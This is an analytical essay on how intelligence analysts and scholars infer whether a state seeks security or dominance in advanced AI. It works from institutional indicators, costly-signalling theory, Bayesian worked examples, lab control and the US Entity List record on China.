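# Institutional and Organizational Indicators of a State's Aims in Advanced AI

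## Why look at institutions to judge a state's aims in AI

Institutional and organizational indicators are observable features of how a country runs its artificial intelligence work, such as who controls the laboratories or how much of the research is secret. Intelligence analysts and scholars of international relations use them to infer what the government wants the technology for, because it is hard to tell a government's purpose from the AI systems alone. The same model, running on the same chips, can summarize contracts for an insurer or intercepted messages for an army.

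Suppose an analyst is watching two foreign states. Each has a frontier lab, meaning an organization that trains the most capable AI models. The two labs' best models perform about equally well, and the states' data centers are about the same size. One government wants economic growth and enough strength in AI that no rival can coerce it. The other wants a lasting lead, large enough to dictate terms to everyone else. The analyst can't tell which government has which aim from model performance and data center size alone.

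*Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) contrasts a "greedy" state with an insecure one. The difference matters because the two call for opposite responses. The standard prescription against a greedy state is deterrence, which means building up military advantages, communicating resolve, and pursuing economic and political policies that weaken the adversary. Using the same policies against a state that is merely insecure gives it more reason to be afraid.

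### Three hypotheses about aims

A government's aims are what it wants its advanced AI program to achieve, as distinct from what the program can do. A *security-seeker* wants safety and prosperity from AI and would accept parity with its rivals. A *dominance-seeker* wants a lasting, decisive advantage over them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe the extreme version of that advantage as the ability to get one's preferred outcome across all levers of power and to hold that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI can deliver it, since the winner would also have to blunt nuclear retaliation, but a state could still pursue it, and its rivals could fear that it will succeed.

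Those two types roughly match Glaser's pair. AI needs a third type, the *hedger*, a state that has not decided to pursue dominance but keeps the option open. A lot of real behavior fits this description, because large data centers and a strong domestic lab are useful whether or not the state later pursues dominance. Hedgers are hard to analyze because the analyst may be looking for an intention that does not exist yet.

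Real governments are messier than any of the three. In the United States, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in 2024 a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. President Trump declared in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both as signs that a race narrative has taken hold in the country. But a commission's recommendation is not a policy, and "winning" could mean market share as easily as mastery. The paper also judges that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", which leaves open that this could change. Any verdict about a state's aims describes the prevailing view within its government at a particular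 time.

### The security dilemma and force posture

The older literature on this problem concerns armies and navies. Its central idea is the security dilemma, which *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) defines as the situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe. Between the world wars, Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever Britain intended. Two governments that both want to be left alone can therefore arm against each other for years, each taking the other's precautions as evidence of hostility. Jervis argues that the dilemma's severity depends partly on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and partly on whether outsiders can tell the two apart. He writes that being able to tell them apart "comes close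 to abolishing" the dilemma.

Others infer a state's plans from its force posture, meaning how it equips, places and readies its armed forces. A state that has only a line of forts, fixed guns and a small army to man them cannot take anyone's territory. Most delegations at the disarmament conferences between the world wars agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy artillery were especially valuable to a state planning an attack. When such differences are visible, peaceful states can recognize one another. They also get warning, because an aggressor has to buy and deploy offensive equipment before using it, which usually takes a while.

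The Soviet Union provided a clear example in December 1988, when Gorbachev announced that six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with assault landing units and the troops and equipment for crossing rivers under attack (*Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)*, 1988). The remaining divisions would take on an "unambiguously defensive" structure. Specialist river-crossing units are mostly useful for advancing, whereas tanks can also help hold a defensive line. A Los Angeles Times analysis, *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, called the withdrawal of the river-crossing units perhaps the most important item because these forces looked particularly offensive to NATO. In the record of the Politburo session of 27 and 28 December 1988, Gorbachev tells his colleagues that critics had heard plenty of nice words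 from Moscow but had seen "not a single tank" withdrawn, and that the cuts had changed how others perceived Soviet policy.

The same episode shows how divided a government can be. The Soviet military had resisted unilateral cuts, and its chief of staff retired at about the time of the speech, officially for his health. The Los Angeles Times analysis doubted that explanation, partly because a Foreign Ministry spokesman in New York had announced the news. It also found no persuasive evidence yet of lower military spending.

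Military posture was never a perfect guide to a state's aims. Jervis notes that "Hitler as well as Maginot built a line of forts", because an aggressor also needs to protect one frontier while attacking across another. Peaceful states sometimes want offensive weapons, for instance to retake ground lost in the first weeks of a war. Jervis thinks nobody could have distinguished offensive from defensive weapons for most of the period between the Franco-Prussian War and the First World War. Montgomery adds in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that a security-seeking state often has to make itself more vulnerable to demonstrate its motives. But inferring aims from posture works often enough to be worth doing, and it works because military equipment is physically suited to some jobs and not to others.

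### Why AI gives no such reading

Rendall and colleagues note that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that existing assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. But even a perfect count would not help much in judging a state's aims. The analyst's two states were assumed to have the same models and data centers, and their aims were still hard to judge.

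*The GPT Dilemma* (Alan Hickey, 2024), written at OpenAI, gives the most systematic account of why institutions help in judging a state's aims in AI. Its key term, *distinguishability*, means how easily other states can tell civilian from military uses of a technology. Hickey takes the term from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. He argues that an observer has to establish that something is military before asking Jervis's question of whether it is for attack or defense, which makes little sense when the object is a warehouse of processors.

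Hickey follows a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data that others adapt to many tasks) through inputs, capabilities, use cases and deployment, and rates some of these parts outright. The ratings are one author's judgments rather than measurements, but their order is plausible.

| Component | Distinguishability, per Hickey | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Very low | Labs guard the details, and a trained model fits in fairly small files |
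| Data | Low | The bulk of training data is general; only later, specialized data hints at a purpose |
| Compute | Low to medium | Large clusters are traceable, but the chips serve every sector |
| Software | Medium | Developers can adapt a civilian application to a military task |
| Information environment | Medium | Models make both forgery and analysis cheaper |
| Hardware | High | Weapons are specialized and expensive to repurpose |

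Computing power ("compute") is the most promising input to watch because it is physical. When Hickey wrote, ASML was the only company making the most advanced chip-printing machines. A site that trains large models also draws power and gives off heat on a scale that satellites and other sensors might detect. An observer could infer from those signs that a state is probably training a large model, but not for whom. Hickey adds that the type of chip might be a clue, since military equipment tends to use rugged, older chips instead of the fastest ones, but concedes that chip type wouldn't reveal intelligence analysis or weapons research, which can use ordinary data-center chips.

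As models improve and become more general, their abilities become a weaker guide to their developers' aims, because an ability such as long-term planning is useful to businesses and military staffs alike. Developers can also change a model's abilities by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small, specialized dataset. A lab could train a model at great expense for civilian customers, and someone else could then adapt it to spot missile launchers in satellite images for a small fraction of the original cost.

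At the stage of use cases, the picture briefly clears, because software eventually meets hardware. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile defense system that works against short- and medium-range missiles and poorly against longer-range ones. In 2009, by Hickey's account, Vladimir Putin supported an Aegis deployment in the Black Sea for exactly that reason: it could do little against Russian missiles, so Washington could aim it at Iran without seeming to aim it at Moscow. The narrowness of the system made the message believable. A general model that can predict the path of a medium-range missile may manage a long-range one too, and then some of that reassurance is gone. (Not all of it, since the interceptors would still lack the reach.)

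For deployment, Hickey suggests thinking of a conversion rate *y/x*, where an improvement of *x* percent in civilian models improves military capability by *y* percent. If the ratio is close to 1, civilian progress brings almost equal military progress, and an outsider can hardly tell the two apart. Hickey judged the ratio to be low in 2024 because models were too unreliable for most military work, but that judgment may be out of date. Patell and Guest report that the U.S. government has since made military AI awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

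Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, argue that states would refuse AI inspections because inspectors would learn too much. Military uses of AI are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and AI is used throughout both the civilian economy and the armed forces. They call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control, since an inspector with enough access to rule out military use would also see commercial secrets and military weaknesses. Nuclear inspections were more tolerable because a visit to a power reactor reveals little about a state's conventional weapons.

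### From the technology to the organization around it

If the model is uninformative and inspection isn't possible, the remaining evidence is how people, money and buildings are arranged around the model. Vaynman and Volpe's chapter describes a precedent for inferring purpose from such arrangements when the technology is ambiguous. In the 1960s, both sides of the Cold War deployed their long-range nuclear missiles in the same way as their space rockets. By the 1970s, military planners had put missiles in hardened underground silos at remote sites so that they would survive an attack, while civilian space agencies, which wanted to lift heavy payloads, kept their liquid-fueled rockets above ground. Each organization built what its mission required, and this unintentionally showed foreign observers what the rockets were for.

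The hope is that AI programs leave similar traces. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, takes a related step by treating distinguishability as a property of countries as well as of technologies. Five features are candidates:

- Control of the labs, civilian or military, may show whose purposes set the research agenda.
- Ownership, private or state, may affect how easily a government can redirect a lab toward its own goals.
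- Secrecy beyond what commerce requires may mean that a government has come to see AI as a matter of survival or is hiding a bid for advantage.
- The siting and protection of data centers may reveal whether a government expects someone to attack them.
- The share of effort that goes to safety may indicate how much risk a government will accept to get ahead.

Each of those sentences contains a "may" because institutions indicate aims less directly than equipment did in the Soviet case. Engineers design river-crossing equipment to cross rivers, but a lab might be secret because its managers fear a foreign army or just a nearby competitor. Incentives and habits link institutions to aims more loosely than engineering links equipment to its purpose. An arrangement is therefore evidence that a state seeks dominance only to the extent that dominance-seeking states would make it more often than security-seeking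 ones.

### Where the analogy with force posture is weak

Unlike tank divisions, most frontier labs belong to companies, so an observer who treats a company's decisions as the government's may misjudge the government's aims. Patell and Guest give three reasons why rivals will watch the labs anyway: governments can buy what companies build, the two may grow closer, and foreigners may believe in close ties that do not exist. For the third reason, they cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. Those researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power. Their reaction explains why rivals infer a state's aims from its companies, but it is not evidence that the inference is correct.

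Software can also be moved and repurposed much faster than armor. In Jervis's account, force posture was valuable partly because it gave warning, and Vaynman and Volpe's chapter suggests that AI could cut the time needed to convert civilian systems to military use from months to hours. That is probably too short for a whole military program, since Hickey includes testing, integration with weapons and compatibility with existing defense systems in the work of conversion, and no army could complete these in hours. But the model itself, which is the main concern, could be transferred or repurposed before an analyst had any reason to look.

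The hardest problem is that a program can change its purpose without any visible change. Jervis wrote that "Minds can be changed, new leaders can come to power, values can shift", but in the world he described, a government that turned aggressive still had to acquire the means of attack. A data center that trains a commercial assistant this month can train a model for weapons design the next, with the same staff. Patell and Guest call the instability of aims the "type shift" problem. They pair it with a "power shift" problem, which is that a state's conduct while rivals can still hurt it is poor evidence of its conduct once they cannot. Institutions are somewhat more reliable evidence than software, since moving a lab under a defense ministry or buying out its shareholders takes time and tends to attract notice. However, a hedging state could leave those arrangements unchanged until it decided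 on its aims.

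## What makes an indicator informative and hard to fake

Outsiders learn about a government both from what it does to inform them, such as giving speeches, and from what it would have done anyway. Jervis named these *signals* and *indices* in his first book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is an act or statement meant to tell others something about the sender. An index is behavior that observers find revealing because they believe the state cannot easily manipulate it. Snyder's profile *Robert Jervis* (2000) summarizes the book as saying that a state can send signals "on the cheap", whereas indices are too costly to fake or too much a part of what the state is.

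The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 has examples of both. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba, which Jervis thought "could have been a bluff". A few days later, Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. According to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020), this report was among the key intelligence that Khrushchev received just before he decided to propose a peaceful settlement. As far as Khrushchev could tell, the order was meant for the hospitals and not, like Kennedy's announcement, partly for Moscow.

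Whether something works as an index also depends on what the observer believes about cause and effect. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) gives the example of social unrest. An analyst who thinks governments start foreign wars to distract from trouble at home will read riots as a warning of aggression, and can be fairly sure that no government staged them to mislead foreigners, but an analyst who rejects that theory learns nothing from the same riots. Similarly, to infer a state's aims from its AI institutions, an observer needs a theory of why a state that wanted dominance would arrange each institution one way rather than another.

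An index loses value once the observed state knows that others are reading it. If the White House had known how seriously Khrushchev would take the hospital order, it could have issued one for Soviet spies to find. An observer then has to ask how difficult or risky it would be to stage the behavior, just as with a signal. The loss is smaller when the behavior is hard to change, as with the missile silos of the 1970s, than when it is easy to change, as with a lab's organization chart. Silos set military rockets apart from space rockets, and a government that left its missiles above ground to look peaceful would have exposed them to attack.

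Snyder treats signals and indices as early names for what scholars now call "cheap talk" and "costly signals". The terms correspond only loosely, because a costly signal is still a deliberate message, one that an insincere sender would lose too much by sending, while an index may have no intended audience. With both costly signals and indices, an analyst still has to judge how much to learn from an observation and how much to discount it for possible deception.

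### How far one observation should move a judgment

The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis about aims than under another. Bayes' rule then gives the size of the update:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior and posterior odds are the analyst's odds before and after the observation. Nobody has a dataset of dominance-seeking AI programs from which to estimate these ratios, so the numbers in the worked examples below are illustrative.

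Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% probability (odds of 1 to 4) that a state seeks dominance. The state's leader then promises in a speech to win the AI race. If the leaders of 60% of dominance-seeking states and 40% of security-seeking states would give such a speech, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 4, and the probability rises to 27%. Suppose instead that the analyst obtains a leaked order to plan attacks on rivals' data centers. If the analyst would obtain such an order from 50% of dominance-seeking states and 5% of security-seeking states, the likelihood ratio is 10. The odds become 10 to 4, and the probability rises to 71%.

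It may help to count states. Of 100 states like this one, 20 seek dominance and 80 seek security. The speech comes from 12 of the dominance-seekers and 32 of the security-seekers, so 12 of the 44 speechmakers want dominance. The leaked order turns up for 10 dominance-seekers and 4 security-seekers, or 10 of 14. Dominance-seekers give the speech more often than they leak the order, yet the speech is far weaker evidence because so many security-seekers give it as well. An analyst who asks only "is this what a dominance-seeker would do?" will overrate it. (For hedgers, the analyst would need a third percentage.)

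Failing to find such an order is also evidence. If none turns up, 10 dominance-seekers and 76 security-seekers remain, so the probability that the state seeks dominance falls from 20% to about 12%. But the 50% figure applies only if such orders leak fairly often. If a state almost never leaks, finding nothing should barely change the estimate.

The rule also explains some disagreements between analysts. An analyst who started at odds of 4 to 1 for dominance, or 80%, would be at 86% after the speech and 98% after the leaked order. That analyst and the one who started at 20% can agree on the likelihood ratios and still reach very different probabilities, without either having made a mistake. Yarhi-Milo distinguishes this from bias, which shows when people with the same prior beliefs and the same uncertainty respond differently to the same evidence.

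Her own evidence suggests that real observers often depart from the rule. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged Soviet intentions, and on how British officials judged Nazi Germany's. Leaders tended to rely on their own theories and on vivid information, such as impressions from meeting the other side's leaders, and sometimes ignored costly actions. Intelligence agencies concentrated on weapons inventories, which they had the expertise to assess. She did not assess who was right about the adversary, but her findings give reason to expect that a prime minister and an intelligence analyst will draw different conclusions from the same AI program.

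Yarhi-Milo also expects hawks to discount even costly reassurance, either as a trick or as something the adversary did for economic reasons. This can be rational. A hawk who thinks dominance-seekers would make the same gesture as often as other states is assigning it a likelihood ratio of 1, so the gesture should not change the hawk's mind. Whether the hawk is right depends on how many dominance-seekers would copy the gesture.

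### What mimicry does to the numbers

*Mimicry* means that a state with one aim copies the visible features of a state with another. Suppose that 90% of security-seekers and 20% of dominance-seekers show a reassuring sign, such as publishing a detailed military AI budget. The sign then favors security by a ratio of 4.5 to 1. An analyst who initially saw a 20% chance that a state sought dominance would lower that estimate to about 5% after seeing the sign.

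If half of the dominance-seekers learn that foreigners find a published budget reassuring, and so always publish one, while 20% of the other half still publish, then 60% of dominance-seekers show the sign (50% plus 10%). The ratio falls from 4.5 to 1.5, and the analyst should lower the probability of dominance-seeking only to about 14%. If every dominance-seeker copied the sign, publication would be slightly more common among them than among security-seekers, and it would no longer reassure anyone who had noticed the copying.

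When dominance-seekers copy a reassuring sign, its absence keeps more of its value as evidence than its presence does. Before any copying, 80% of dominance-seekers and 10% of security-seekers kept their budgets hidden, a ratio of 8 in favor of dominance. With half of the dominance-seekers copying, the figures are 40% and 10%, a ratio of 4. A hidden budget would then raise the analyst's estimate from 20% to 50%, while a published one would hardly lower it. Some reassuring signs are therefore more informative when they are missing than when they are present. This holds only if few security-seekers have their own reasons to withhold the sign, and many may have them.

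Online job platforms are a measured example of this kind of decay. MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes platforms that let workers state for free how many hours a week they had for new work. The indicator was useful early on, when workers who reported high availability got more invitations and were more likely to sign contracts. Eventually 88.6% of workers marked themselves as available for 30 or more hours a week, however busy they were, and those who claimed full-time availability accepted invitations barely more often than the others. Unlike these workers, a government usually has to spend money or effort to copy a sign, but it also has more to gain.

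Rising powers with hostile goals have especially good reasons to copy the behavior of states without them. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) argues that such a power risks provoking opposition while it is still weak, so it often prefers to cooperate now and pursue its goals later. The paper's example is China in the early 2000s, which had not yet shown significant ambitions to overturn the existing order. This did not give American observers much reassurance, since a China with such ambitions would have behaved the same way to keep its economy growing and avoid containment. A state that expects AI to greatly increase its power is in a similar position.

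Some hostile states will not bother to hide their aims. Yoder notes that in formal models of reassurance, the greediest states consistently reveal or even exaggerate their goals, because they would rather press their demands immediately than wait. A state may also pretend to want more than it does, because when two governments bargain over something they both want, each gains by seeming more determined than it is. A boast about winning the AI race could therefore come from a security-seeking state that hopes for concessions, which is one more reason to give such a boast a ratio near 1.

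### When copying does not pay

Mimicry stops when it costs the mimic more than it brings in. Call what a state gains when others believe its reassurance the benefit of belief. A reassuring signal separates the two types, meaning that security-seekers send it and dominance-seekers do not, when

cost to a security-seeker ≤ benefit of belief < cost to a dominance-seeker

If the benefit of sending a signal is 10, a signal that costs a security-seeker 4 and a dominance-seeker 15 will separate them, because only the security-seeker will send it. If it costs each of them 8, both will send it, and if it costs each of them 12, neither will. A signal's informativeness depends on the difference between the two costs, so a very costly gesture can still reveal nothing. Yoder likewise writes that a credible signal must be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender but need not be costly to an honest one.

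The condition as written assumes that both types gain equally when others believe them. Patell and Guest argue that powerful AI would make these gains unequal. In their model, a state is about to gain a decisive advantage, and a rival can start a preventive war first. War would reduce each side's payoff by *c*. An aggressive state would gain *V* from exploiting the advantage, while a restrained one would gain nothing. Before the rival decides whether to attack, the state can spend an unrecoverable amount *m* to look restrained.

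A restrained state will spend up to *c* to be believed, since that is what the war would cost it. An aggressive state will spend up to *c* + *V*, because being believed lets it avoid the war and then dominate. With *c* = 10 and *V* = 30, the limits are 10 and 40, so the aggressive state would match any amount the restrained state was willing to spend. A signal can separate the two types only if it costs an aggressive state more than that state gains from being believed, and this gain is larger than a restrained state's.

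This simplified model gives the rival only two choices, war or no war, and assumes that the advantage arrives, which Patell and Guest themselves doubt. But a smaller prize only narrows the gap between the two limits. As long as *V* is above zero and both types give up the same amount, the aggressive state can always match the restrained one.

Security-seeking states also have trouble signaling their aims. Yoder examines the reassuring acts that scholars most often recommend, such as cutting forces, signing arms control agreements and building only defensive weapons, and finds that most of them also hurt honest states. A state that disarms to reassure one rival is weaker against all the others. An arms control agreement has to favor the rival to be convincing, because a hostile state would willingly sign one that favored itself. Many honest states will therefore hold back or send only weak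 signals, which are the easiest to copy. Analysts should not read much into a state's failure to make a major reassuring gesture.

### Four kinds of cost and their AI examples

In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to make a signal costly. Quek extended the list to four by asking whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and whether the amount depends on what the sender does afterwards. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

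| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | AI examples in the CSET brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Policy statements; votes in multilateral bodies; public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Licensing and registration of algorithms; large investments in test facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Sustained verification of AI systems; accounting for the use of AI chips in data centers |
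| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: the sender can offset the cost by how it acts | More interpretable models; help with AI investment standards; alternative design principles |

All the examples require a state to give something up, but several would require no greater sacrifice from an insincere state than from a sincere one.

A government ties its hands when it makes a promise it would suffer for breaking. In principle this is the ideal signal, because a sincere state keeps its word and loses nothing, but it works only if someone would notice a breach and punish it. Yoder points out that a hawkish public is unlikely to punish a leader for going back on a concession to a rival, and he cites experiments in which people punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. Allies might punish a broken promise, but only if they dislike the change of course, the state needs them and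 they have an alternative to the alliance. Patell and Guest add that a state with a decisive advantage might care much less about its reputation, though they think it would still lose something, since it would be ruling as a tyrant when it could have prospered without doing so.

How informative a promise is also depends on its content. A state seeking dominance loses nothing by promising to test its models and then testing them, since it also wants models that work. It would give up more by voting for a specific limit on military AI, provided that outsiders could detect a violation.

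In Patell and Guest's model, a commitment that ties a state's hands can also be good evidence of how the state will act but poor evidence of what it wants. If the penalty for exploiting the advantage is at least *V*, an aggressive state will make the promise and keep it, because it gains nothing by breaking it. The rival is safe but learns nothing about the state's aims, since both types behave identically. The types would separate only if the aggressive state preferred an immediate war to leaving its advantage unused, which is an unusual preference.

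A sunk cost is money the state can't recover, whatever it does next. CSET's example, test facilities, is a weak signal of this kind because a state seeking dominance can use them to test weapons and may benefit from them more than a state seeking security would. Licensing and registration are harder to judge. They slow domestic developers, which hurts a state trying to win a race, but they also give the government a list of who is building what, which it would want if it planned to take over its labs.

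A sender bears installment costs later, whatever it does in the meantime. Quek gives the example of an American nuclear base abroad, where building the base is a sunk cost and maintaining it is an installment cost. Patell and Guest find that installment costs fail to distinguish security-seeking states from aggressive ones for the same reason that sunk costs do, because an aggressive state will bear them and exploit its advantage afterwards. However, their model assumes that both types face the same costs, which may not be true of CSET's examples. If foreigners can check how a state uses its AI chips, a security-seeker gives up some privacy, whereas a dominance-seeker may have to reveal or abandon the training runs it wants to hide, which could be much more costly. If accounts of chip use go only to the state's own ministries, this difference disappears.

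Reducible costs are the least familiar of the four. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters in a crisis. It pays immediately but recovers some of the cost if it fights, because fewer of its people die, and this makes its threat to fight more believable. To reassure others, a state instead needs a cost that it recovers by showing restraint. CSET's example of interpretable models, whose workings people can understand, doesn't obviously fit. The developer pays more at first and later benefits from greater reliability, but so does a general who wants dependable weapons. Joining the work on investment standards also benefits a state seeking dominance, because it gains a say in the rules. Alternative design principles might distinguish restrained states from those seeking dominance if the design gave up an ability useful mainly for attack, but this is difficult to do in a general-purpose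 model.

Patell and Guest suggest a purer version, in which the state places assets in escrow and forfeits them if it violates its commitment. The deposit would have to be worth at least what the state could gain through dominance, and nobody knows how to value that gain. Patell and Guest acknowledge that such arrangements are nearly unprecedented.

People do not necessarily find the most informative signals the most convincing. In December 2017, Quek ran four survey experiments with 1,707 American adults, one each on tied hands, sunk costs, installment costs and reducible costs. Participants read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory, and that the threat had cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, then rated how likely X was to carry it out. In the first three experiments, only the high cost made the threat more credible than one with no cost. Reducible costs raised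 credibility even at the low level. The participants were members of the public judging threats between imaginary countries, so the results may not carry over to officials judging reassurance. Still, they suggest that observers react to the size of a cost, while the separation condition depends on who bears it.

Who bears the cost of a signal is a particular problem in AI. CSET warns that private companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that not all signals are intentional. If a company gives up revenue to delay a model, that may be evidence of the company's aims, but it is weak evidence of the government's unless the government ordered the delay or paid for it.

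### Questions to put to every indicator

The arithmetic and the separation condition lead to four questions, illustrated here with a register of AI chips that records what each large data center is doing, roughly as in CSET's accounting example.

An indicator is less informative when other motives could explain it. For example, a government might keep a chip register to collect taxes, enforce export rules or plan its power grid. The more innocent and hostile reasons there are for the same behavior, the closer the likelihood ratio gets to 1.

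A state seeking dominance gives up little by keeping a register that only its own officials can read, and foreigners learn almost nothing from it. The register becomes much more informative if foreign inspectors can compare it with the machines, but the state then faces the trade-off between transparency and security that CSET describes. An indicator's visibility also affects what an analyst can conclude from not finding it.

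*How expensive is the indicator to fake?* If inspectors check a state's register of data centers, the state could deceive them by building an undeclared data center with its own chips, power supply and staff. That would be expensive and might fail. An analyst should weigh this against what the state would gain from the deception, which could be a great deal for a state seeking dominance. The analyst should also check whether the government would pay for the fake itself or could make a company pay.

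*How fast can the state reverse it?* A government can expel inspectors in a day, although the expulsion would itself be a warning. Reversal matters because aims change, and Patell and Guest calculate how much risk of change a rival can tolerate. Suppose a signal has fully convinced the rival that a state is restrained today, but there is a probability *p* that the state will be aggressive by the time it has its advantage. If the rival would lose *c* by fighting a preventive war and *L* by being dominated, it prefers peace only while *p* is at most *c*/*L*. With losses of 10 from war and 100 from domination, the rival prefers war once *p* exceeds 10%.

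## Military or civilian control of AI labs

If a defense ministry runs a country's frontier labs, its officers will mostly choose research that helps win wars. Civilian managers with products to sell will choose differently. A government that mainly wants economic growth also has little reason to put soldiers in charge of its best engineers, many of whom would leave, but a government that wants dominance might accept that loss. An outsider might therefore learn something about a state's aims from who controls its labs, though much depends on what "control" means.

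### Four meanings of control

Whoever *commands* a lab appoints its managers and sets its research plans, but a body that *funds* the lab can shape those plans without giving orders. The people who *use* the models decide what the models do in practice. Someone may also be able to *refuse* a use, as when a company sells its model to an army on condition that the army not use it for certain tasks.

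These powers often belong to different people. After the Second World War, the U.S. Office of Naval Research funded much basic science at American universities, often with no obvious naval purpose, and left professors in charge of the work. With AI, the military can instead use a lab's models without commanding the lab. The U.S. military began using Claude, Anthropic's model family, in connection with various operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). No military officer commanded Anthropic, which sold the same family of models to ordinary businesses.

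Of the four, use and the power to refuse matter most for judging a government's aims. Use shows what the government is doing with AI now, and the power to refuse affects what it could do next without anyone else's agreement. Unfortunately, command is the easiest to observe, because the organization chart shows it.

### What an outsider can measure

Kot offers the most detailed list of indicators, covering the technology, the company and the country. The technology indicators follow Hickey's account of how AI models move from inputs to deployment. Kot adds the other two levels because governments do not react to technology alone. For example, Washington worries much less about Taiwan's long dominance of advanced chip production than about China's technological rise.

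At the company level, Kot separates a firm's ties to the military from its ties to the state, since a state-owned firm might make only consumer goods and a private one only weapons. The country level matters because firms under foreign sanctions can reopen under other names, and if enough do, foreign governments start judging the country instead of each firm. The main country-level measure here is civil-military integration, the extent to which a country's civilian and defense industries share technology, staff and facilities.

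| Level | Feature | What an outsider would look for, per Kot |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Defense business | Share of revenue from defense clients; joint projects with military-linked institutions |
| Company | Leadership | Number of executives and board members with military backgrounds |
| Company | Joint research | Membership in defense innovation zones, labs or shared platforms |
| Company | Ownership | Shares held by the state or by military-affiliated investors |
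| Country | Coordination | A national strategy for integration and a high-level body to run it |
| Country | "Spin-on" | Laws and policies that help civilian firms enter military research and procurement |
| Country | "Spin-off" | Military technology or firms moving into civilian markets |

Some of these measures work poorly for AI. Defense's share of revenue is a useful measure for a shipyard, because a warship takes up a dock that could have held a tanker. But a lab can train a model for civilian customers and supply a military version at little extra cost, so an army may depend on the model even if defense provides only 1% or 2% of the lab's revenue. A coordinating body is also an ambiguous indicator. Kot points out that a government may create one because its civilian and military sectors do not work together; if they already did, it would not need one.

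The list also has no measure of a company's power to refuse the government, though it includes the government's veto rights over companies. Kot comes closest by remarking that American AI companies' growing willingness to take defense work could be a sign that the two spheres are less separate than they were.

These features all show how easily civilian technology could reach the armed forces. A security-seeking state wants that too, because it needs an up-to-date military to deter its neighbors.

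### How Washington read China's firms

Kot tested the framework on American export controls toward China. The framework predicted that Washington would restrict technology more tightly when it saw China's civilian and military sectors as more integrated, and when it saw Chinese companies as more subordinate to the state. Kot used the strictness of the controls as a proxy for how threatened American officials felt. Kot traced both over time, mostly through English-language sources, and collected the entries on the U.S. Entity List, a register of foreign organizations subject to American export restrictions. A language model sorted the entries by the government's stated reason for each listing.

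Until 1971 the United States embargoed nearly all trade with China, on the assumption that anything China gained would end up helping its army. In the 1980s the two countries cooperated against the Soviet Union. The distinction between China's military and its civilians did not matter then, because the United States was supplying the military with torpedoes and artillery-locating radar and helping with its fighter jets.

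The distinction between military and civilian buyers became important after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. The United States stopped selling arms to China, but American companies still wanted to sell computers there, so officials decided to treat the two kinds of buyer differently. Under rules introduced in 1996, companies could sell computers capable of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second to civilian buyers in China without a license. The limit for military buyers was 2,000 million. The distinction seemed workable because China's economic reforms were turning state factories into corporations and private firms were multiplying. In some cases, though, the military and civilian sectors were barely separate. In 2005 a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defense conglomerate that behaved much like a commercial company, formed a joint venture with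 the American defense contractor Harris. The venture reportedly made military-grade communications switches, among other products.

The growth of the Entity List shows the strain on the US policy of treating military and civilian buyers in China differently. In May 2019 the list held 132 Chinese entities listed for supporting military end uses in China. By March 2025 it held 712, and these additions made up 66% of the increase across the categories Kot counted. At least 471 of the Chinese listings cite "military modernization" and 175 cite "military-civil fusion", China's name for its integration strategy. In October 2022 Washington largely gave up the distinction for advanced chips and the machines that make them, and required licenses for exports to any buyer in China.

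Kot concludes that the record largely supports both predictions. The record also fits a simpler explanation. Relations between the two countries worsened over the same years, and hostility could have produced both the tighter controls and the belief that every Chinese firm works for the army. Kot acknowledges this problem and proposes to settle it by comparing two periods of equal hostility, one in which China's sectors were easy to tell apart and one in which they were hard to tell apart, though two such periods may not exist.

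The Entity List evidence has another weakness. An agency that wants to restrict a company has to publish a reason, and military modernization is an acceptable one. Huawei's listing in 2019 rested mainly on violations of sanctions against Iran, and Kot thinks that pressure for trade concessions also played a part. Agencies may also make mistakes or rely on weak evidence. The Pentagon removed the phone maker Xiaomi and the sensor maker Hesai from a separate list of Chinese military companies after they took legal action. Some analysts suspected that the Pentagon had good evidence but did not want to disclose it in court, so outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence was weak.

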